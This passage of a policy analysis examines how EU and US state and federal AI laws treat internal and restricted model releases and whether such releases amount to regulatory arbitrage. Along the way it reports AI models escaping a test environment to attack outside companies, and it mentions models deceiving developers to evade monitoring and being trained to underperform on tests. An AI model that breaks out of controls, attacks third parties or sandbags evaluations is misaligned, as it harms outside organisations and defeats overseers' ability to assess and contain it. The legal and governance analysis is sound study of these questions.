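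The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which gets no exemption once a company puts the resulting system into service. Pistillo distinguishes the two by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes improving a production process in a pilot plant or full-scale factory.

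This comparison gives two tests for AI research, its scale and its purpose. A "model organism" passes both. This is a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the fault safely. A model trained to help researchers understand how neural networks compute their answers also passes both. Google DeepMind's simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies would also count as science. By contrast, research into using AI chips more efficiently, or into training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, is product-oriented.

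Under this approach, Heron's developer could train a small copy of Heron to lie, study how to detect the lies, and claim the exception for the copy. It could not claim the exception for Heron itself if Heron was helping to design the company's next commercial model.

The comparison with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Pure science can also be done on an enormous scale. One of the papers announcing the Higgs boson, a particle found with the Large Hadron Collider, had about 3,000 authors, and that work was not product development. The EU's data protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A court that preferred that definition would exempt more of what AI companies do.

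Purpose is no easier to judge. A developer might study a new training method out of scientific curiosity, publish the results, and use the method in its next product a year later. It is unclear whether the original work was scientific or product-oriented, and the company has an incentive to choose the description that avoids the law.

Article 2(6) also leaves a gap by referring to "AI systems or AI models". A company could build a system solely for science around a general-purpose model that it had not built solely for that purpose. Pistillo leaves open whether the exception would then cover the system, the model or both.

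OpenAI would probably struggle to rely on Article 2(6) for the Hugging Face incident. A test of hacking skill can produce scientific knowledge, but a company that sells models also runs such tests to decide what it can safely sell. The comparison with REACH doesn't help OpenAI much either, because the European Chemicals Agency expects controlled conditions to limit the exposure of people and the environment. OpenAI ran the models in a closed test environment, but its controls failed. But the exception depends on why a company built a model, so a failed control would not by itself disqualify a model that OpenAI had built purely for science.

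### The incident under state law

State law addresses internal use much more directly than EU law, yet it probably did not require a report on this incident. Only California's law was in force in July, but New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the result would have been similar there.

Arnold and Llerena go through the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death, injury or very large losses, and nothing known about the incident comes close.

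The remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is a closer fit.

The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but this may not amount to deception. They may have just used every means available to complete the task, and it was not publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This is easier to show, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

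Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident demonstrated a worrying ability, but most improvements in AI models do too, and a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. On the other hand, a model that attacks an outside company without instructions demonstrates a failure of control as well as a skill, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the law also requires the risk to involve mass casualties or very large losses, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting.

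The computation threshold could provide another way out, as McCandlish suggested of an incident involving Hugging Face, because the definition concerns only frontier models.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition requires a developer to report only if a model was being deceptive or an incident points to a larger danger, even though officials often need a report to find out whether either is true.

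Even a compulsory report might not have helped much. State law requires little more than the date and a short summary. Officials would not learn from either how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, or whether it had seen warning signs earlier. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

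### Gaps in four sets of rules

The incident exposed weaknesses that Kwon and Casper had described about six months earlier. They compared how the EU, California, New York and a proposed US federal law treat models that only their developers use. The federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems.

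| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials could learn about an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, when a developer puts a system built on the model into service in the EU, but no court has ruled on this | The developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
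| New York | Yes, for large developers, if the model has a link with the state | The same as California, plus a register of developers |
| Proposed federal act | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

The federal bill would give officials by far the most information, since they could examine the model itself. Its main penalty is a ban on deploying a system without complying, but it defines "deploy" as releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not affect a company that never planned to release its model.

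Kwon and Casper find three recurring gaps in the rules, one of which is uncertainty about when internal use begins to count. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Suppose 20 engineers use Heron in May, 200 in June and 2,000 in July. The company would have to decide for itself when the use became extensive, and it could choose July.

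Another gap arises because an internal model can change quickly. Customers want a product that behaves the same from week to week, so a developer has a reason to release distinct versions. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools and copy it for different purposes. If the company assesses Heron in January and changes it slightly each day in February, Heron may be much more capable by March even if no single change was large enough to count as material. Both the EU code and the state laws largely let the developer decide when its changes are material in combination.

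The last gap is that outsiders can't see what a company does with its own models. Customers, researchers and journalists may notice problems in a public product even if the company doesn't mention them, but they normally have no access to an internal model. New York's register will identify the large developers but not their internal models, and the risk summaries that states receive don't include the test data behind them. In the EU, developers have to provide the detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market.

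The Hugging Face incident partly supports this point. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, five days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. If the models had attacked only OpenAI's computers, people outside the company might never have known.

The comparison is too favourable to the EU on one point. Kwon and Casper write that the code of practice ensures that regulators hear about serious security breaches even if a developer never releases the model, but that the code applies only to models the Act already covers. A developer that successfully argued that its internal model was outside the Act would not have to report such breaches either.

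### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident. The AI Office also gained some of the expertise that CEPS found lacking in June. The office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

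Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that this was the first use of the new powers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

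*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine developers simply for refusing to answer such a request. This makes a request useful even when the law is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe, so the AI Office is entitled to ask how they test and secure those models, and the answers may reveal a good deal about internal ones.

Officials still face a circular problem, which Kwon and Casper describe for internal models generally. To show that the law covers a model, officials may need to know how much computation went into training it and what the company uses it for, but they may not be able to demand those facts until they have shown that the law covers it.

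In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the summer's incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. In the Anthropic case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

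Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in the original report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Those who think it does not can point to the exclusion for research and testing before release. That exclusion also has a practical reason, since developers have to test models to discover dangerous abilities, and imposing every duty before the first test could discourage testing.

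This argument is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling it, and a test of a model on the market is not a test "prior to" release. It is stronger for the research model. The Commission could answer that the exclusion protects the test that OpenAI designed, not an attack on a company that had never agreed to take part. But the exclusion covers testing as an activity, and its wording makes no exception for tests that go wrong. The Commission would have a better answer if it had evidence that OpenAI had already used the research model in its business.

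*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open as early as December. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. If it investigates OpenAI, it may not need to decide whether the Act covers the research model, because it could base its case on Sol. That would be safer for the Commission in court, but developers would still not know what duties they have for a model that never leaves the company.

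## Is restricted release regulatory arbitrage?

On the evidence so far, restricted release has let developers avoid few legal duties, and none of the 2026 releases clearly looks like an attempt to avoid one. Some cases are still unresolved because outsiders don't know who used a model in the EU, or how a developer decided that a retrained version didn't need its own report.

The table compares six models against the main triggers. It leaves out California's safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk, because these don't depend on a release. The California column assumes that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU column assumes that European customers could buy GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

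| Model | Who could use it | California's transparency report | EU duties for models on the market | Would a public-access rule like China's cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", March 2025 | The public | None, no law yet | None, the duties began in August 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Owed | In doubt, depends on use in the EU | No |
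| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | Vetted defenders | In doubt, depends on whether OpenAI had "substantially modified" GPT-5.5 | Owed, as part of GPT-5.5 | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Vetted users | Probably met by the report on Fable 5 | Owed, as the same model as Fable 5 | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | About 20 organisations | Owed | In doubt until the broad release in July | No |
| OpenAI's research model, July 2026 | OpenAI's own staff | Avoided | In doubt, lawyers disagree | No |

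Only one model certainly avoided California's report while the law was in force, and it never had an outside customer. A rule based on public access would not cover five of the six models. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will use nearly the same test as California. The federal review adds no duties because it is voluntary.

### What regulatory arbitrage means

In finance, arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In regulatory arbitrage, the difference in cost comes from the law. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) describes parties who exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" by restructuring the deal to reduce their regulatory costs while leaving its economics largely unchanged.

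In *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, Pollman (2019) retells Fleischer's example of a company that would be easier to govern well if it were incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same in either place. Pollman adds the example of Facebook, which changed its terms before the EU's data protection law took effect. The change moved the handling of 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, which faced weaker privacy rules.

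Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, explains why such gaps last. Suppose a bank that owns a $100 share must hold extra capital, which costs it $1. If the bank instead buys a derivative, a contract that pays the same as the share, the extra capital costs only 50 cents. The same investment then costs $101 in one form and $100.50 in the other. Trading normally closes a price gap, but this one stays open until the rule changes. A loophole in AI law would likewise stay open however many developers used it.

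Arbitrage differs from evasion, which breaks the law, and from ordinary avoidance, in which a company gives up the regulated activity. Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell the model to five banks without publishing a transparency report.

If the developer sells the banks access to Heron and publishes nothing, it breaks California's law, which is evasion. If it decides the sale isn't worth the trouble and keeps Heron to itself, it lawfully avoids the duty but loses the customers. Arbitrage would fall between these two. The developer could have its own engineers run Heron over the banks' code and sell the banks a list of flaws. No outsider would have access to the model, so the developer could argue that it had not deployed Heron, yet the banks would get most of what they wanted.

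Partnoy objects to calling arbitrage "perfectly legal" because its lasting cost advantage raises questions of fairness and efficiency that the phrase hides. Pollman notes that scholars also use "avoision", coined by Leo Katz, for conduct that could be lawful avoidance or illegal evasion.

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the term covers and warns against using it for every kind of legal avoidance, because that encourages the view that all regulation is futile. A narrow definition is especially useful here because every restricted release falls outside some rule that applies to public products. Under a broad definition, all of them would count as regulatory arbitrage, regardless of what the developer did.

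### Where restricted release fits among known loopholes

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe ways companies might get around the EU AI Act. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to whether a company tries to leave the law's scope, qualify for an exemption or be placed in a less regulated category. Because the Act was too new for much evidence, they mostly predict behaviour from earlier episodes in other industries.

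A company can avoid a law by changing what it does just enough that the law no longer applies. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues expect AI companies to distance their systems from the EU market while still earning money there. For example, a company could run its models outside the EU, where a person would read the output and make a decision that affects Europeans.

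A restricted release fits this tier if the developer forbids use in the EU but profits from Europe in some other way. Selling Heron only to American banks for their American business would not fit, because the developer would be giving up the European market.

The exemptions tier covers companies that disguise ordinary business as an activity the law exempts. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, an example Yew and colleagues take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. In AI, a company might present commercial work as research, or separate the two so poorly that research results end up in its products. A developer that called fifty paying customers "evaluators" would belong in this tier.

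Companies can also accept that a law covers them but try to qualify for a less strictly regulated category. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules. Light trucks carried an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. The AI equivalents include choosing tests that make a model look weak, training it to underperform on them, and distilling a small model from a large one to stay below the computation threshold.

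Staying below the EU's threshold of 10,000 business users could be another such strategy, though it would achieve little for a model already above the computation threshold.

Yew and colleagues do not list restricted release as a strategy in its own right. A developer would need to combine it with something else, such as a ban on European use or a misleading research label.

### Three tests for a release

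Three tests follow from these definitions, and a release must meet all of them to count as regulatory arbitrage.

Restricted release can be regulatory arbitrage only if the developer has lighter obligations than it would for a broad release of the same model, because arbitrage depends on a difference in regulatory treatment.

Fleischer's definition requires the economics of the deal to stay much the same. For a model, the closest equivalent is who can do what with it. A restricted release changes that, because most would-be customers get no access. Facebook's users, by contrast, kept the same service when their data moved to a different legal regime.

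Whether restricted release is regulatory arbitrage can depend on the danger in question. Giving a model to fifty organisations instead of the public greatly reduces the chance that a stranger will use it for an attack. It does much less to prevent the model from accidentally damaging the systems of a bank that would have used it either way.

Restricted release is regulatory arbitrage only if the developer chose it because of the rule and would otherwise have released the model differently. Partnoy's original definition covered transactions "designed specifically" to benefit from differences in regulation. In a later article, Partnoy also considers whether the people responsible reasonably believed that they deserved the lighter treatment. That belief is more reasonable for a developer that thinks releasing to vetted recipients is safer than for one that chose its recipients to fit a loophole.

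Outsiders can judge a company's motive for restricting a release partly by comparing what it saved with what it gave up. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. Even if compliance cost ten times as much for a frontier model, or €4 million, a saving of that size can't explain Anthropic's decision to restrict release. The company promised its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave up public sales of its best model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company might fear fines or an inspection more than paperwork.

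### The tests applied to the six models

Releasing Claude Mythos Preview to only fifty organisations did not reduce Anthropic's obligations in California, though it may have reduced them in the EU if Anthropic's contracts kept the model out of Europe. But limiting access greatly changed the substance of the release, and avoiding EU law would not explain why Anthropic also withheld the model from the American public.

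The system card is further evidence about motive. In a passage quoted by CMS, Anthropic calls it alarming that the world seems on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. A company trying to escape regulators' attention would be unlikely to publish that. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because a company could want stricter rules in general and still avoid a particular duty.

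A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, makes a more specific complaint about the company's voluntary policy. According to the post, the system card implies that Anthropic regarded the model as publicly deployed by 7 April. If giving the model to partners was public deployment, the risk discussion was late, because many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. That would breach Anthropic's own policy, but it wouldn't be arbitrage. The charge of arbitrage would be stronger if Anthropic had argued that a release to partners wasn't public and then published nothing.

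**GPT-5.6** is the easiest case. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model at the administration's request. OpenAI would otherwise have released it more widely, and had to give California the same report either way.

**GPT-5.5-Cyber** is harder to clear of regulatory arbitrage, because OpenAI may not have had to report on it separately and apparently published no system card for it, even though it refused much less than the public version. Arbitrage usually means changing a product's legal form while keeping its substance, but here the legal form might have stayed the same while the product became riskier.

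There is still a gap between the product and its legal treatment, so the case would come close to Fleischer's definition if OpenAI had used a variant to avoid a report. No public evidence suggests that it did. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to vet the users of a model that refuses less, and by November it was publishing a system card for its latest cyber model.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 alongside its public version, Fable 5. *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, points out that Anthropic could have released only one of them. Because it released both with a joint system card, the split does not seem to have spared it any regulatory duties.

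OpenAI's research model got lighter treatment in California, but OpenAI also had no customers for it. Kwon and Casper describe commercial reasons for internal use that have little to do with regulation. Employees can work with versions that don't refuse requests, connect them to private code and let them start training runs. Developers would want to do this under almost any law, so OpenAI's internal use is poor evidence that it was trying to avoid one.

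**Gemini 2.5 Pro** fits the pattern best in substance, because the public could use the "experimental" model much like a finished product. But the release was broad, and Google had no binding reporting duty to avoid in March 2025. The "experimental" label let Google postpone a report it had promised only in general terms.

In one hypothetical release that meets all three tests, Heron's developer drops its plan to sell the model in Europe after its lawyers calculate the cost of complying with the AI Act. It then gives access only to a security firm in Chicago and forbids European use of the model. The firm uses Heron to find flaws in European banks' code, its engineers write up the results, and the developer takes a share of the fees. The Act might still cover the firm's system because the banks use its output, but the developer could argue that it had never placed the model on the EU market.

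Restricted release makes regulatory arbitrage easier. Pollman argues that companies engage in less arbitrage when laws come bundled with things they need, such as customers, investors and skilled workers. A developer that left the EU altogether would lose all its European customers. By contracting with only a few recipients, it can keep one model out of the EU and continue selling its others there.

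### What critics actually allege

Few critics explicitly accuse developers of regulatory arbitrage. *The Capability-Capping Pattern*, an April blog post by the company Tech Jacks Solutions, comes closest. It suggests that AI companies are managing regulatory pressure by deciding what their models can do, and leaves open whether the motive is safety or strategy. Part of its evidence is that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it had trained to be less capable at cyberattacks, while Mythos Preview remained restricted, but that timing is consistent with either motive.

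Yew and colleagues cite a 2023 chapter by Liane Colonna, who asks in its title whether the AI Act's research exemption is a "mechanism for regulatory arbitrage". But her question concerns only that exemption and predates Project Glasswing by more than two years.

Others usually write about gaps or loopholes. Kwon and Casper find "gaps" in the rules for internal use, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that Glasswing leaves too much to companies' judgment. A gap is a fault in the law and can exist even if every developer behaves well, whereas accusing a developer of arbitrage requires evidence about what it did and why. Showing that a gap exists is therefore only part of proving arbitrage, but critics can make a case for changing the law without proving it.

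### Revenue and influence without outside checks

The first complaint is that a developer can profit from a model that almost no outsiders can examine. Kwon and Casper's point that outsiders can see little of internal models partly applies to restricted release too. Fifty partners may notice problems, but a university researcher without access can't look for them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise calls for safeguards that cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

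A developer can gain more from restricted release than payment for access. According to Just Security, many organisations with weak defences are likely to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access to powerful models. Several Glasswing partners sell such services, so early access could win them customers. The developer that grants this access would gain influence over those partners.

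But most of the legal duties don't depend on how many customers a model has. Anthropic and OpenAI also published system cards when they announced the restricted releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. A developer that publishes the same report it would have published for a broad release has not used the restriction to avoid reporting.

This answers the charge of arbitrage for those two models but doesn't fully answer the complaint about outside checks, because a system card is the developer's own account and only people with access to the model can repeat its tests. GPT-5.5-Cyber apparently had no system card.

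A public launch would also have helped researchers less than it might seem, because the filters Anthropic planned for public models would have blocked many of the most worrying requests. Independent researchers need special access to study how the unfiltered version behaves, whether or not the public can use the filtered one.

### Private companies deciding who benefits

Just Security also objects that a private American company decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves. European governments were largely left out and questioned why a company was making decisions that affected their national security. Schools, hospitals and utilities with small security budgets, in the United States and abroad, may also lack access.

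This is a serious complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that Anthropic avoided a rule. Neither California's transparency report nor the EU's risk assessment determines who may buy a model. If Anthropic had complied with both, it could still have chosen the same fifty organisations.

Companies also no longer make this choice entirely on their own. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could have the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not give approvals for private companies' releases. If the two sources are right, the government now has a say in who gets access, but the hospitals and foreign governments left out are no better protected than before.

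### A reward for keeping models out of sight

If duties begin only when a model reaches customers, a developer has a reason to delay offering it to them. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product regulation, which usually assumes that a company develops a product first and that the danger begins when the product is sold. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit detailed protocols before and during trials.

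Stricter treatment of restricted releases could make matters worse by leading developers to keep models for internal use. Suppose a report on Heron costs $2 million to prepare, and the five banks would pay $1.5 million for access. A developer that had to publish the report before supplying the banks would lose $500,000 on the deal, so it might not release Heron at all. If it expected $300 million from a public launch, the cost of the report would hardly matter. A duty to publish that starts with the first customer therefore discourages small releases more than large ones.

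An additional penalty for limiting access would lead some developers to keep their models internal, where outsiders learn even less about them. Others would sell to the public sooner, since they would face the penalty only if they cautiously limited access.

The figures are invented, and the real effect is probably small for the largest developers, which write system cards anyway. But in California, moving from internal use to one customer adds a duty, while moving from five customers to the public may add none. The law therefore rewards keeping a model entirely internal, but may not reward limiting its release to a few customers. A rule based on public access would reward both.

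### Staged access as a safeguard

Restricted release can also be defended on its merits, since fewer users mean fewer chances for misuse. CEPS (2026) offers an optimistic reading of Glasswing as a new kind of responsible disclosure. In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can fix it before criminals find out. Anthropic did something similar with a whole model by giving it to defenders first. CEPS accepts that this reading depends on assumptions but finds them plausible.

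The EU's Code of Practice supports this defence. In *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, the compliance lawyer Kuśmierz writes that the Code's guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing a model's weights. It also suggests offering the model only through an interface the developer controls. Kuśmierz sees Anthropic's handling of Mythos as an example of this approach and thinks other developers may soon need to follow it.

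On this view, a restricted release can be a way to comply with the EU's rules. It is hard to accuse a developer of defeating a law's purpose by taking a precaution that its official guide recommends.

But restricting release doesn't replace a developer's other duties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) presents gradual and gated releases as possible responses to different levels of risk, and argues that this variety makes openness about release decisions particularly important. It also notes that EU rules require developers to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a release. If the Act covers a model, a developer that vets fifty customers complies only if it also explains its decision to the AI Office, however careful the vetting.

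### What happens when access leaks

The defence also depends on keeping unapproved users out. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic and that the group still had access about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

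A leak of this kind is less serious than the theft of a model's weights, because the developer can close the account once it finds the intruder. It also gives access to only a few curious people, far fewer than the millions who could use a public product.

A restricted release reduces the number of possible attackers, but if the developer also removes filters, each intruder may get a more dangerous tool than the public would. Anthropic did not block its partners' suspicious requests, so a criminal who took over a partner's account could get help that a filtered public version would refuse.

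The Mythos leak reportedly came through a contractor, so vetting the fifty recipients alone would not have prevented it. The developer's suppliers and the partners' employees also need checking. Just Security also argues that restriction only delays the spread of such capabilities, because competitors, including Chinese companies, are likely to develop similar ones. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair before competitors catch up.

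The protection also weakens as the list of recipients grows. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 39 per cent. With 200, the number in Project Glasswing by June, it is about 87 per cent. Better security at each organisation could keep the total risk down, but a developer that quadruples its list needs to check whether its original risk assessment still holds, even where the law doesn't require a new report.

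## Proposals for moving the trigger

Lawmakers who want to change what the current laws cover could make duties depend on the company instead of the release, extend them to internal use, or exempt small releases that meet certain conditions. To compare these options, suppose that Heron's developer spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and can use the model internally, share it with 52 organisations, offer it to 12,000 business customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

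### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that duties should begin once a company's spending on AI passes a threshold. Its sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This wording would cover Heron's developer in all four cases, whoever used the model.

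They consider training computation a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind also do better at many tasks when given more computing time to answer, which a count of training operations does not include. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models, more than a year later, suggests their concern was justified.

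Their approach also makes it less important to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer might have to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous new abilities it had found in models it was training, storing or supplying. Between disclosures, it would report any major decision likely to add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. OpenAI could not have avoided such a rule by arguing that GPT-5.6-Cyber was only a version of an older model, but it would still have had to judge whether the added risk was substantial.

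Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so US law largely regulates the bank itself. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of its maker's conduct, so the law regulates the product first. The bank comparison suits restricted release, because its safety depends on how carefully the developer vets customers, monitors accounts and supervises contractors.

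A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its work among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous models may come from companies that spend less, and they admit they do not have a very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. If a start-up spent $200 million on a model that is excellent at hacking and then published the weights, the rule would miss the release, even though publishing weights is the most open kind of release. Yet the rule would apply to Heron when only the developer's engineers used it.

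### Two versions of a federal bill

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

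In September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as deploying a model | Supplying it to a third party, except for developing or assessing it | Supplying it to a third party, except mainly for developing or evaluating it |
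| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with extra duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | A licensed auditor every six months | A yearly audit, plus a licensed evaluator for the very largest companies |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
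| State laws overridden | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Both versions require a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, and making it available to one outside customer counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act adds duties based on spending, so it partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan. Its threshold of $1 billion over three years is about a third of theirs. The very largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Heron's developer, which spent $4.5 billion, would fall in the middle group.

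Compared with the state laws, both versions also make it harder to open a restricted model to the public without a new report. They define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and they give publishing the weights as an example. Moving Heron from 52 organisations to 12,000 customers might also qualify. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set the criteria.

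The FRONTIER Act would give restricted release an advantage it doesn't have in California. If a developer released a model under confidentiality obligations, it could delay its public report "for reasons of security or national security". It would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the release, and publish it when it first supplied the model without those obligations.

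Project Glasswing might have qualified if its partners had signed suitable confidentiality terms. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so the public might never have seen the report. The bill limits neither the number of recipients nor the length of the delay. A developer could try to put 12,000 business customers under confidentiality terms, though it would have trouble giving a convincing security reason.

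Neither version treats internal use as deployment. The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A licensed evaluator would also examine those risks for the largest developers.

A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the attack on Hugging Face. After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the bill, sought to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

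The June draft was better suited than the FRONTIER Act to leaks from a restricted release. It counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as an incident, which arguably covered unapproved people getting into Mythos Preview. The Act drops that category and keeps unauthorised access to the model's weights, which the intruders are not reported to have had.

A developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, or up to $30 million for leaving a report unpublished for 30 days. Smaller frontier developers could also be fined.

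A developer could still avoid the report by training its model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. This is a serious weakness because some of the most capable models are already below the threshold.

### Testing before the first customer

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of systems above a computation threshold to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

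The bill's definition of deployment includes giving anyone access outside the developer's custody, so the 52 organisations, like the public, would have to wait for Heron. A model that stayed with its developer would escape the ban, as Kwon and Casper found, but officials could still ask for its weights. If the developer handed them over, thieves could steal them from the government as well as from the developer.

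### What the federal bills would do to state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The three-year limit in the June draft was a much smaller version of that ban.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet introduced for frontier AI but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" is untested, and Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots if companies could obey it only by retraining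 their models.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the exchange Bullock would accept, in which federal rules replace state rules on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill would override. But the bill forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that this doesn't cover a law already in force.

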